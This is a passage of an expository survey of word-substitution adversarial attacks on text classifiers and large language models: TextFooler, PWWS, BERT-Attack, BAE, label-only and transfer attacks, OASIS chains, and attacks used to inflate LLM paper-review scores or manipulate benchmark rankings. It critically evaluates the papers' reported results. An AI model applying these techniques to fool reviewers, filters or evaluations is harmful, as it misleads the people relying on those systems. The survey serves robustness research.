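They also tried to harden the model through 100 rounds of finding new triggers and retraining on them. Training only on reviews with triggers raised accuracy on negative reviews with triggers from 3.0% to 48.8%, and accuracy on clean reviews from 82.5% to 83.9%. When the original reviews were mixed in, accuracy under attack was only 32.9%. Every trigger in training and testing was at the start of the review, so the model may simply have learned to discount the opening words, much as Jia and Liang's retrained model learned to ignore the last sentence.

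## TextFooler and the replacement of words by synonyms

HotFlip needs access to the victim model's parameters, and it produced very few whole-word changes that met its rules for preserving meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs only the victim model's output probabilities and replaces words with synonyms until the predicted label changes. Later papers on word replacement commonly use TextFooler as a baseline.

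### How TextFooler works

The attack first ranks the words of a text by importance, much as DeepWordBug does, except that it deletes each word instead of replacing it with an unknown token. A word's importance score is the fall in the probability of the correct label when the word is deleted. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. It then removes stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when", from the ranking because replacing them would spoil the grammar.

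TextFooler takes the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each:

1. It finds up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the original word.
2. It keeps only those that are the same part of speech.
3. It puts each of these into the text and discards any that lower the text's similarity score too far. The score comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers.
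4. It sends the surviving versions to the victim. If any of them changes the label, the attack returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and moves on to the next word.

TextFooler finds synonyms using word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Ordinary embeddings would be a poor source of synonyms because they place words that occur in similar contexts close together, and antonyms such as "cheap" and "expensive" occur in similar contexts.

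The paper's prose describes step 3 as a comparison with the original text, but its pseudocode compares each candidate with the text as altered so far. Under the pseudocode's rule, small shifts in meaning could add up without any of them failing the check.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives "A charming film with a clever script" a 94% probability of being positive. All the scores in this example are invented. Deleting "charming" lowers the probability to 70%, "clever" to 79%, "script" to 90% and "film" to 92%. The attack starts with "charming" because it has the highest importance, 24 points. The similarity threshold is 0.80.

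| Original word | Candidate | Similarity | Probability of "positive" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | charm | – | – | Rejected as a noun |
| charming | seductive | 0.71 | – | Rejected as too dissimilar |
| charming | delightful | 0.95 | 95% | Not used |
| charming | lovely | 0.94 | 91% | Not used |
| charming | quaint | 0.89 | 66% | Kept |
| clever | cleverly | – | – | Rejected as an adverb |
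| clever | smart | 0.88 | 61% | Not used |
| clever | crafty | 0.85 | 42% | Kept, and the label changes |
| clever | cunning | 0.82 | 37% | Not used |

Both "cunning" and "crafty" change the label. "Cunning" lowers the probability further, but the attack chooses "crafty" because it keeps the text closer to the original. The model classifies the resulting text, "A quaint film with a crafty script", as negative. The attack changed two of the seven words and used 14 queries: one for the original text, seven for the deletions and six for the candidates. A thesaurus might well list both replacements, but they are fainter praise than the originals, so a reader could reasonably find the new review less favourable.

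### Results on BERT and older models

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives their results for BERT. MR contains short film reviews, and Yelp contains customer reviews. SNLI and MultiNLI contain sentence pairs for textual entailment, and TextFooler changed only the second sentence of each pair.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
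|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

Older models did even worse. On IMDB, an LSTM fell from 89.8% to 0.3% and a convolutional network from 89.2% to zero.

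Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler changed ten words or fewer in each IMDB review, but their percentages suggest about eight words when it attacked the convolutional network and 13 when it attacked BERT. On AG's News, it changed more than one word in five, which is a lot for an attack meant to go unnoticed.

The fake news result is weaker than it looks. TextFooler easily made the model label real articles as fake, but it was much harder to make the model label fake articles as real, which is what someone spreading false stories would want. DeepWordBug similarly had more trouble passing spam off as legitimate messages than getting legitimate messages labelled as spam.

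Most of the attack's effectiveness comes from ranking words by importance. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random and changed the same share of each text, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR instead of 11.5%, and 80.8% on AG's News instead of 12.5%. Removing the sentence-similarity check had much less effect, lowering accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2%. In their example, a review calls animated faces "very expressive", and the attack replaced "expressive" with "diction" when the check was off and "affective" when it was on. "Affective" is an adjective, like the original word, but it is not a synonym.

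TextFooler's examples made for one model did not transfer well on IMDB, where other models still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. They transferred better on SNLI, where other models classified 49% to 68% correctly. Retraining BERT on TextFooler's examples slightly raised its accuracy under attack, from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

### What readers made of the examples

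Jin and colleagues also showed 100 altered texts from MR and 100 from SNLI to native English speakers, with two judges for each task.

| Measure | MR (made to fool an LSTM) | SNLI (made to fool BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the originals, out of 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered texts, out of 5 | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for both versions | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

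If the 15% disagreement on SNLI came entirely from changes of meaning, about 13 of the 85 points that BERT lost would not be errors. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency between judgements, for which the paper gives no baseline.

The paper describes three kinds of mistake the attack makes. The attack can pick a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when it changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". It can break the grammar, as when it replaced "biking" with "motorcycle". In entailment, it can also change the correct answer. If the first sentence mentions a kid in a red hat, "a kid is running" follows from it but "a girl is running" does not. Later studies with more readers found that many substitutions change the meaning.

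### Other sources of synonyms and other searches

Attacks that replace words with synonyms appeared both before and after TextFooler, and they differ mainly in where they get the synonyms and how they search among them.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had already used the same adjusted embeddings, along with a language model that removed words unsuited to the context. They search with a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 altered versions of a text and favours those that bring the attacked model closest to the wrong label. It creates each new version by taking each word at random from one of two existing versions, then replacing one more word. The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM, compared with 52% when the same replacement step ran greedily on a single version.

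Twenty volunteers gave the altered reviews their original label in 92.3% of responses. They rated the similarity of the original and altered reviews at 2.23, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, but it is about 40% of the way from "very similar" to "very different".

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler had a success rate of 95.8% on SNLI, against 70.0% for the genetic attack. The comparison is unfair. The 70.0% matches the figure in the earlier paper on the genetic attack, which used a different victim model, let the attack change at most a quarter of the words, and counted an attack as successful only if it turned entailment into contradiction or the reverse. TextFooler also succeeded if the model answered "neutral".

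PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes its synonyms from WordNet. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, also let it swap a name for another of the same type, choosing the one that occurs most often in texts with other labels. For each word, PWWS finds the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability the most, and records the drop as ΔP. It also measures the word's saliency S, which is the drop when an unknown token takes the word's place. It then replaces words in descending order of

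softmax(S) × ΔP

where softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. The weights are less influential than the name of the method suggests. A word with a saliency of 0.3 gets only e^0.3, or 1.35, times the weight of a word with a saliency of zero, so ΔP mostly determines the order.

Replacing words in a good order mainly reduces the number of replacements needed. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, replacing words from left to right reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 10.0% and changed 15.1% of the words. PWWS reduced it to 5.5% and changed 3.8%. On AG's News, however, a similar network kept 56.7% accuracy under PWWS. In one of the PWWS paper's successful examples, replacing "funny" with "laughable" made the classifier label a positive review negative, though "laughable" is often an insult. TextAttack's version of PWWS takes replacements only from WordNet, and its only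 two constraints prevent it from changing a word twice or changing a stop word.

WordNet has no synonyms for many words. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) instead uses HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words can replace each other if they have the same sememes in at least one sense. This method found an average of 13.9 substitutes per word on IMDB, compared with 3.6 from WordNet and 3.4 from embeddings filtered by a language model.

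Two words can have the same sememes without being synonyms. WordNet yielded no substitutes for "pie", while HowNet yielded "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and about 60 others. Swapping one food for another rarely affects whether a review is favourable, but it does change the review's meaning.

Their search method, particle swarm optimisation, also keeps 60 versions of the text. It repeatedly replaces some of the words in each version with words from that version's best form so far and from the best form of any version, and occasionally changes a word at random. With substitutes from HowNet, it succeeded against BERT on 91.2% of short film reviews, compared with 74.8% for a greedy search using the same substitutes.

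People gave 72.0% of the successful examples their original label, compared with 90.0% of unaltered reviews. Zang and colleagues also loosened the limits on the genetic attack, which raised its success rate against BERT from 66.2% to 83.5% but lowered the valid share of its examples from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the success rate by the valid share gives valid examples for 49% of the reviews before the change and 47% after it, so the looser limits did not produce more valid examples.

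### Candidates from a masked language model

A thesaurus or a table of embeddings gives the same synonyms for "poor" whether the text describes poor service or a poor family. In 2020, several attacks began using BERT to find words that fit the sentence.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, rank words by masking each in turn, then take BERT's most likely predictions for each position as candidate replacements. They leave the text unmasked when generating candidates, because "dog" would be as good a guess as "cat" for the blank after "I like the", whereas BERT tends to suggest words related to "cat" when that word is in the input. This also means that BERT needs to run only once for the whole text. The attack ranks the words only at the start, which *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) calls static.

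BERT-Attack was more efficient than TextFooler on reviews and news. On Yelp, it lowered BERT's accuracy to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, using 273 queries, while TextFooler lowered it to 6.6% by changing 12.8%, using 743 queries. Attacking an IMDB review took 16 seconds with BERT-Attack, 42 with TextFooler and 2,582 with the genetic attack. TextFooler did better on SNLI, lowering accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack, perhaps because an eight-word sentence gives BERT little context.

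BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, since both can fit the same gap in a sentence. Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks, but acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated words. People labelled 91% of original IMDB reviews correctly and 85% of altered ones. On MultiNLI, the figures were 90% and 70%. Li and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the many words shared by the two sentences in each pair, since changing those words makes the task harder for people. A simpler explanation is that some of the changes altered the correct answer.

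*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks the original word and uses BERT to fill the gap, and it can also insert new words next to the original. To keep BERT from replacing "good" with "bad" in "the food was good", it requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. On MR, replacement alone reduced BERT's accuracy to 44.1%, while replacing words and then inserting others reduced it to 19.2%. CLARE, another attack from 2020, also fills masks, and it can replace words, insert them, or merge two neighbouring words into one.

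BAE's replacements read better than TextFooler's. Given "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". In one set of reviews, people rated the naturalness of the originals at 4.26 out of 5, BAE's versions at 3.91 and TextFooler's at 3.17. Jin and colleagues found a much smaller drop for TextFooler in their own grammar ratings.

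In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on MR only to 30.7%, compared with 11.5% in the original paper. Differences in settings, such as a stricter similarity threshold, are a likely cause.

The next table compares the six attacks against BERT on IMDB reviews. The success rates for the genetic attack, PWWS and the HowNet attack come from Zang and colleagues, who used texts of at most 100 words and allowed changes to at most 25% of the words in each text. The other three rates are calculated from the accuracies in each attack's own paper.

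| Attack | Source of candidates | Search | Main constraints | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | Adjusted embeddings | Genetic algorithm | Word distance, fit with context | 87.5% |
| PWWS (2019) | WordNet, names | Greedy, by saliency and effect | Synonyms, or names of the same type | 73.0% |
| TextFooler (2019) | Adjusted embeddings | Greedy, by deletion | Part of speech, word and sentence similarity | 85.0% |
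| HowNet attack (2019) | HowNet | Particle swarm | Part of speech | 98.7% |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT, word visible | Greedy, by masking | No antonyms in sentiment tasks, sentence similarity | 87.5% |
| BAE (2020) | BERT, word masked, with insertions | Greedy, by deletion | Part of speech, sentence similarity | 81.2% |

Small differences in the last column mean little. The BERT-Attack paper also ran the genetic attack against BERT on only 50 IMDB reviews, and the accuracies it reports imply a success rate of about 50% instead of 87.5%. Zang and colleagues chose PWWS as a baseline because it did better than TextFooler in almost all of their experiments, although it looks weaker than TextFooler in the table.

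More recent attacks also change individual parts of TextFooler's method. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) uses a large language model to generate synonyms and leaves names and pronouns unchanged, since replacing them usually alters the meaning. It keeps the sentence-similarity check, partly to catch replies in which the model adds text to the requested list of words. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) returns to WordNet for synonyms but chooses which words to replace with LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a model's decision.

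### Large language models as reviewers

Two papers from 2025 tested word-replacement attacks on large language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. These models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results may not hold for current systems.

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an author could get a better review from a language model by changing a few words of a scientific paper. The model scored each paper from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity. Because papers are long, the researchers first had the model review the unaltered paper, then looked for passages whose wording reappeared in the review. They allowed changes only in those passages, and only to the 50 most important words.

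TextFooler's success rate on GPT-4o was 0.95 on one collection of conference papers and 0.92 on another. An attack counted as successful if the sum of the scores for eight aspects, which could be at most 80, rose by at least one point. Raising clarity from 6 to 7 was therefore enough if nothing else changed. The average rise on the first collection was 4.3 points, or about half a point per aspect.

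Raising a paper's score by one point is a much weaker test of an attack than changing a classifier's label. An attack on a film review classifier succeeds only if the model stops predicting the correct label. Papers have no agreed correct score, so a one-point rise shows that the model is inconsistent, but not that its second score is worse than its first or that a rejected paper would now be accepted.

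Chance may account for part of the rise. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.3, so the same paper could get different scores on different runs. The attack used an average of 54 queries and kept the version with the highest score. If the sum varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of 20 scores for an unchanged paper would be about 1.9 points above the average. Variation of that size would not explain a rise of 4.3 points, but it would often be enough for a "success".

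Lin and colleagues report no test in which the models scored unaltered papers repeatedly. Their significance test does not rule out chance, because it compares the original score with the best score an attack found, and the best of many scores tends to be higher even if the edits do nothing. On GPT-4o, inserting punctuation marks inside words succeeded 90% of the time, and rewriting sentences in the style of the Bible succeeded 88% of the time. Such similar rates for very different edits could mean that the model is sensitive to almost any edit, or that much of the effect is noise.

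Some of the edits changed what the paper said. In one example TextFooler replaced "model" with "paragon", and BERT-Attack replaced "implicit" with "explicit", which reverses the meaning. Readers still had trouble noticing such changes. When shown an original paper and an altered one, they picked out the altered one 63% of the time for TextFooler. For BERT-Attack the figure was 50%, no better than guessing.

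### Large language models answering exam questions

*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) altered 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with BAE and with DeepWordBug. Because the questions have correct answers, the results are easier to compare with those for classifiers. The attacks used the probabilities of the four answers, which makes them score-based, although the paper calls them white-box.

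| Victim | Accuracy before | Under BAE | Under DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 52% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 53% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 47% | 47% |

BAE's success rates here are between 20% and 30%. On film reviews, it succeeded against BERT about 50% of the time with replacements alone, and nearly 80% with insertions as well. The lower rates may be due to more robust models, but the task is also different. A review often contains several words that signal its sentiment and that an attack can replace, while rewording a factual question may have little effect on whether a model can answer it.

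Even these drops may overstate the effect of rewording. The attacks could change the instructions as well as the question, and one edit replaced the prompt word "Answer:" with "note". The models could produce only a single token, and any reply other than a valid letter counted as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy may come from replies in the wrong format.

Dubrovsky and colleagues mainly wanted to find changes that lower one model's score without affecting its rivals' scores, which would let someone manipulate a ranking. They added a constraint that accepts an altered question only if the target model gets it wrong and the other models get it right. With Mistral-7B as the target, BAE lowered its accuracy from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69% to 71%. The constraint guarantees much of this pattern, since it rejects questions that the other models get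 wrong, but the result does show that enough altered questions meet it to affect a ranking.

The evidence for the other targets is less complete. BAE lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy to 47% when that model was the target, but the score for Llama-3.1-8B in the same run covers only college chemistry questions. All three scores from the BAE run that targeted Llama-3.1-8B also cover only those questions. The paper compares these chemistry scores with each model's accuracy on the full set of questions, so the apparent drops of up to 37 points may partly reflect how hard the chemistry questions are.

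## Attacks that see only the model's final answer

TextFooler and similar attacks choose words by how much they change the victim model's output probabilities, which an attacker who sees only the label cannot measure. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) introduced an attack that needs only the label. It starts with a heavily altered text that the model already misclassifies, then moves the text closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

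They describe the attack as the first label-only one for text. *TextDecepter* (2020) had made the same claim four months earlier, and Lowd and Meek had probed spam filters in 2005 using the filters' yes-or-no answers.

### Working backwards from a wrong answer

Suppose a classifier correctly labels "The actors give warm and truly funny performances" as positive. The labels and similarity scores in this example are invented.

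The attack picks 30% of the word positions at random, which is three of the eight words if it rounds up. It replaces these words one at a time with random synonyms, taken from the same adjusted embeddings that TextFooler uses, until the label changes. It then restores each original word separately and checks the label. Restoring "funny" makes the label positive again, so that word stays changed for now. Restoring "warm" or "actors" does not, so the attack puts them back in order of similarity to the original text, stopping before the label becomes correct.

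| Step | Text | Label | Similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | The performers give tepid and truly silly performances | Negative | 0.60 | Starting point |
| Restore "warm" | The performers give warm and truly silly performances | Negative | 0.75 | Kept |
| Restore "actors" as well | The actors give warm and truly silly performances | Positive | – | Undone |
| Find a closer synonym for "funny" | The performers give warm and truly comical performances | Negative | 0.84 | Kept |
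| Try "actors" again | The actors give warm and truly comical performances | Negative | 0.91 | Final text |

The last two rows belong to a genetic search. For a word that still differs from the original text, the search tries the original word and then up to 50 synonyms, keeping the text closest to the original that still fools the victim model. It maintains about 30 versions of the text, mixes pairs of them word by word, and repeats this for up to 100 rounds.

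Restoring words accounts for most of the reduction in the number of words the attack changes. In attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring words cut this to 6.0%, and adding the genetic search cut it to 3.1%.

The attack had less information than TextFooler but lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, and changed about half as many words. However, the paper gives no query counts, and one round of the search could take around 1,500 queries, more than TextFooler used on average for a whole IMDB review. The attack also sets no minimum similarity to the original text, and the average similarity on SNLI was only 0.45.

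Readers gave the original label to 96% of the altered IMDB reviews and 92% of the SNLI examples. One published SNLI example changes "ski resorts" to "skating resorts", which makes the model's new answer, "neutral", correct.

### What the successors improved

Most later research sought better adversarial texts within a fixed query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed per text. TextHoaxer (2022) represents the word replacements as shifts in embedding space and adjusts them with estimated gradients. LeapAttack (2023) also estimates gradients, but aims to make the estimates more useful by converting back and forth between words and points in that space.

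*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates each word's importance from changes in the predicted label. It starts from a text that already fools the victim model, because changing one word there often flips the label, while changing one in the original text rarely does. If changing a word brings back the correct label, that word's position gains weight, and if the label stays wrong, the position loses weight. The search then focuses on restoring or replacing words in low-weight positions.

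*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) improved the restoring step. Maheshwary and colleagues rank the possible restorations once, but each restoration changes how much the others would help, so HQA-Attack ranks them again after each one. To find better synonyms, it samples a few and uses their similarity to the original text to estimate which direction to search in embedding space. The attacker can compute this similarity without querying the victim model.

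SSPAttack (2023) simplifies the attack to finding an adversarial text and then undoing unnecessary replacements. LimeAttack estimates word importance with a method for explaining a model's decisions, then runs a beam search. HyGloadAttack combines search techniques to avoid getting stuck on a text that no small change improves.

Yu and colleagues compared attacks on BERT under matched conditions, with a limit of 2,000 queries per text. TextHacker succeeded on 63.2% of AG's News items, compared with 54.7% for the 2020 attack and 52.0% for TextHoaxer. On IMDB, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5% of reviews, the 2020 attack on 77.0% and TextHoaxer on 78.8%. The 2020 attack had succeeded on 98.9% of IMDB reviews in its own paper, so the query limit probably lowered its success rate substantially.

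*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on BERT with much smaller query budgets. The attacks all used the same random start, so they had the same success rate, for example 94.6% on short MR reviews with 150 queries. They differed in the share of words they changed.

| Attack | MR, 50 queries | MR, 150 queries | IMDB, 400 queries | IMDB, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
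| Maheshwary and colleagues (2020) | 31.0% | 24.1% | 22.9% | 18.8% |
| TextHoaxer (2022) | 21.6% | 15.8% | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| LeapAttack (2023) | 23.6% | 14.7% | 19.9% | 9.3% |
| HQA-Attack (2024) | 25.2% | 14.4% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| LBA (2026) | 14.0% | 12.1% | 4.2% | 3.7% |

All the successors clearly beat the 2020 attack, but until LBA, newer attacks did not consistently improve on older ones. For example, TextHoaxer changed fewer words than LeapAttack and HQA-Attack in three of the four columns.

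LBA saves queries by screening candidate texts before sending them to the victim model. It proposes a random synonym at one of the changed positions and scores the new text on similarity, number of words changed, grammar and fluency. It also estimates the position's importance from earlier label changes. LBA then queries the model only with candidates that pass a partly random test on these scores.

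Volunteers gave the original label to only 63% to 70% of the altered MR reviews, depending on the attack. Guo and colleagues do not report how accurately volunteers labelled the unaltered reviews, but GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of them correctly, so many of the attacks' successes on short reviews may not be valid.

### OASIS and chains of attacks

*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) searches for the best sequence of existing attacks without changing the attacks themselves. Different attacks succeed on different texts, so a second attack can sometimes fool the victim model where the first has failed. OASIS selects and orders three attacks from a pool of seven, aiming for a high success rate and few changed words.

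An evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II searches for chains of attacks that cannot improve on one aim without doing worse on the other, evaluating each chain on 100 MR reviews with BERT as the victim. A further rule picks the chain closest to the best values of both aims. The selected chain runs HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. VIWHard uses a model trained on the attacker's own computer to find important words and a masked language model to replace them. Each attack in the chain starts from the original text with whatever remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. A result counts only if at most 10% of the words have changed and similarity is at least 0.9.

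The search used a population of 30 for ten generations, which allows up to about 330 evaluations, including repeats. Testing every possible chain would have been no more work, since there are only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210.

Chen and colleagues then used the same chain on four other datasets and five victim models. They tested Qwen2.5, a large language model, twice, once with only instructions and once after training on the task. They compared OASIS with the seven single attacks and two combinations that other researchers had put together by hand. Each cell gives the success rate of OASIS, followed by that of the best competing attack.

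| Victim | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG's News | Yahoo (questions) | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 52.3 / 48.2 | 60.3 / 59.1 | 79.8 / 76.1 | 85.2 / 81.4 |
| LSTM | 38.7 / 35.2 | 42.5 / 42.2 | 66.1 / 62.2 | 89.3 / 81.4 |
| DistilBERT | 44.8 / 43.8 | 36.8 / 36.3 | 61.2 / 55.6 | 75.1 / 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5, instructions only | 48.7 / 47.2 | 60.4 / 53.6 | 51.5 / 49.4 | 40.1 / 38.3 |
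| Qwen2.5, trained | 42.0 / 41.6 | 41.2 / 40.4 | 56.5 / 55.8 | 64.2 / 61.3 |

OASIS came first in all 20 comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.9 points, with a median of about two. Its advantage is larger for an attacker who doesn't know which single attack works best against the victim. On Yelp, HQA-Attack succeeded on 73.9% of reviews against DistilBERT, SSPAttack on 58.2% and LimeAttack on 19.0%. Against Qwen2.5 with instructions only, LimeAttack led with 38.3%, followed by HQA-Attack with 16.1% and SSPAttack with 14.7%.

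The rules of a test also affect how attacks rank. TextHacker, which had beaten TextHoaxer in its own paper, succeeded on only 19.0% of Yelp reviews against DistilBERT, compared with TextHoaxer's 63.8%. TextHacker minimises the number of changed words and ignores sentence similarity, so the 0.9 similarity threshold probably lowered its success rate.

One result casts doubt on the smaller gains. Chen and colleagues also built a chain from the three attacks that did best individually on the MR reviews, starting with HQA-Attack. Against the trained Qwen2.5 on Yahoo, this chain succeeded 49.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% for HQA-Attack alone. Adding attacks after the first should not lower the success rate, so either the attacks run under tighter limits inside a chain or the results vary by several points between runs. If the results vary that much, the 12 gains of less than three points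 could be due to chance.

### Asking the model how sure it is

If a chat model returns only an answer, an attacker can prompt it for its confidence as well. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) uses two prompts for each confidence estimate. The first is for several guesses at the answer, 20 for the two classification tasks and six for harder yes-or-no questions. The second is for the model's confidence in each guess, on a five-step scale from "highest" to "lowest". The attack converts the ratings to points, adds them up for each label and treats a label's share of the total as its probability.

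Like TextFooler, an attack that uses the model's stated confidence can work forwards from the original text. The attack picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each and keeps a replacement if the stated confidence in the current label falls. In one example, a positive review calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised the score for "negative" from 0.13 to 0.33. Changing "look" to "heed" then raised it to 0.78, which flipped the label.

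The table compares success rates with those of two ordinary label-only attacks.

| Victim | Task | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Confidence elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | SST-2 | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | AG's News | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | StrategyQA (yes or no) | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | SST-2 | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B | AG's News | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
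| Mistral 7B | StrategyQA (yes or no) | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

Formento and colleagues attribute the results to the models' fairly accurate confidence estimates. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack did best on StrategyQA, where confidence was least informative. Llama's AUC was 0.66 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.97 on SST-2 (0.5 is chance). Both models answered only about 60% of the StrategyQA questions correctly, so many of their correct answers were probably close to guesses, which a small change to the text could flip.

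The method requires a victim model that reports its confidence when prompted, so it would not work on a moderation filter that returns only "allowed" or "blocked".

### Building examples on other models

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses scores from their own models, called surrogates, in place of the target's hidden scores. Examples made for a single model often transfer poorly to others, as TextFooler's did on IMDB. The IMDB examples by Maheshwary and colleagues did little better, with other models still classifying 74% to 87% of them correctly.

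Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, used four surrogates at once. To attack BERT, for example, they used two related models, an LSTM and a convolutional network. Each surrogate n has a weight wₙ, and the attack tries to lower

Σₙ wₙ × (probability of the correct label − highest probability of any other label)

Because the attacker can't know which surrogates most resemble the victim, SEP-Attack uses four deliberately different sets of weights. For each set, it replaces important words until 20% of the text has changed, then restores the least useful replacements until only 15% has changed. It repeats this ten times, producing up to 40 candidates.

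The attack then makes small synonym changes to each candidate and checks whether the surrogates still give the wrong answer. A candidate that works only with one exact wording is less likely to fool a different model. The attack sends the ten best candidates to the victim model and succeeds if any of them changes the label.

The next table gives success rates against BERT. Each rival in the last column could send 100 queries.

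| Dataset | Average words | SEP-Attack, 10 queries | Best query-based rival, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| AG's News | 43 | 58.8% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 152 | 93.0% | 45.9% |
| IMDB | 215 | 99.1% | 45.4% |

SEP-Attack's large leads on long reviews are partly due to the 100-query budget. TextFooler, one of the rivals, can't even finish ranking the words of an average Yelp review within that budget. SEP-Attack can also change about 32 words in an average IMDB review, and Liu and colleagues measure its performance only by success rate, so it is unclear how many of the results are valid. The comparison on MR is fairer, and SEP-Attack leads by seven points there.

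SEP-Attack's elaborate choice of weights and candidates adds little to its success rate. On AG's News, the rate was 58.8% with the full method, 57.3% with random weights, and 58.4% without the final selection step. The paper's summary of these tests shows a larger benefit on Yelp, but only because it lists SEP-Attack's rate there as 99.1%, while the rate is 93.0% in the other results for the same setting.

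SEP-Attack also worked on systems whose training data the attackers did not have. On Yelp reviews, it succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google's sentiment service and 64.1% against Alibaba's, compared with 37.1% and 59.8% for the best competing attacks. Against GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 64.4% of Yelp reviews and 32.3% of AG's News items. SEP-Attack relies on ten attempts per text, while *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses a stricter test in which the attacker gets one attempt and has to train the surrogate on different data from the victim's.

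### Real services and real costs

Papers on label-only attacks usually justify them by saying that real services hide their scores. Liu and colleagues made this argument for HQA-Attack, but when they later tested SEP-Attack, they also ran TextBugger and another score-based attack on the Google and Alibaba services. Those attacks need scores, so both services appear to return them, as several others did in the 2018 tests of TextBugger. Assuming that scores are hidden is too strict for such services, though it suits systems that return only a label.

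Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, tested attacks on four fact-checking systems. The attacks could use only true-or-false verdicts and at most ten queries per claim, a limit chosen because commercial services restrict and charge for queries. TextFooler and three similar attacks, which had to get scores from a surrogate model, succeeded at most 3.9% of the time on the three modern systems. This is far below SEP-Attack's results, but Bethany and colleagues used a single surrogate, short claims and stricter checks on meaning.

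A limit of ten queries would rule out most of the label-only attacks described here, whose papers commonly allow 1,000 or 2,000. Even an attacker who can make that many queries may attract attention by sending hundreds of nearly identical texts.

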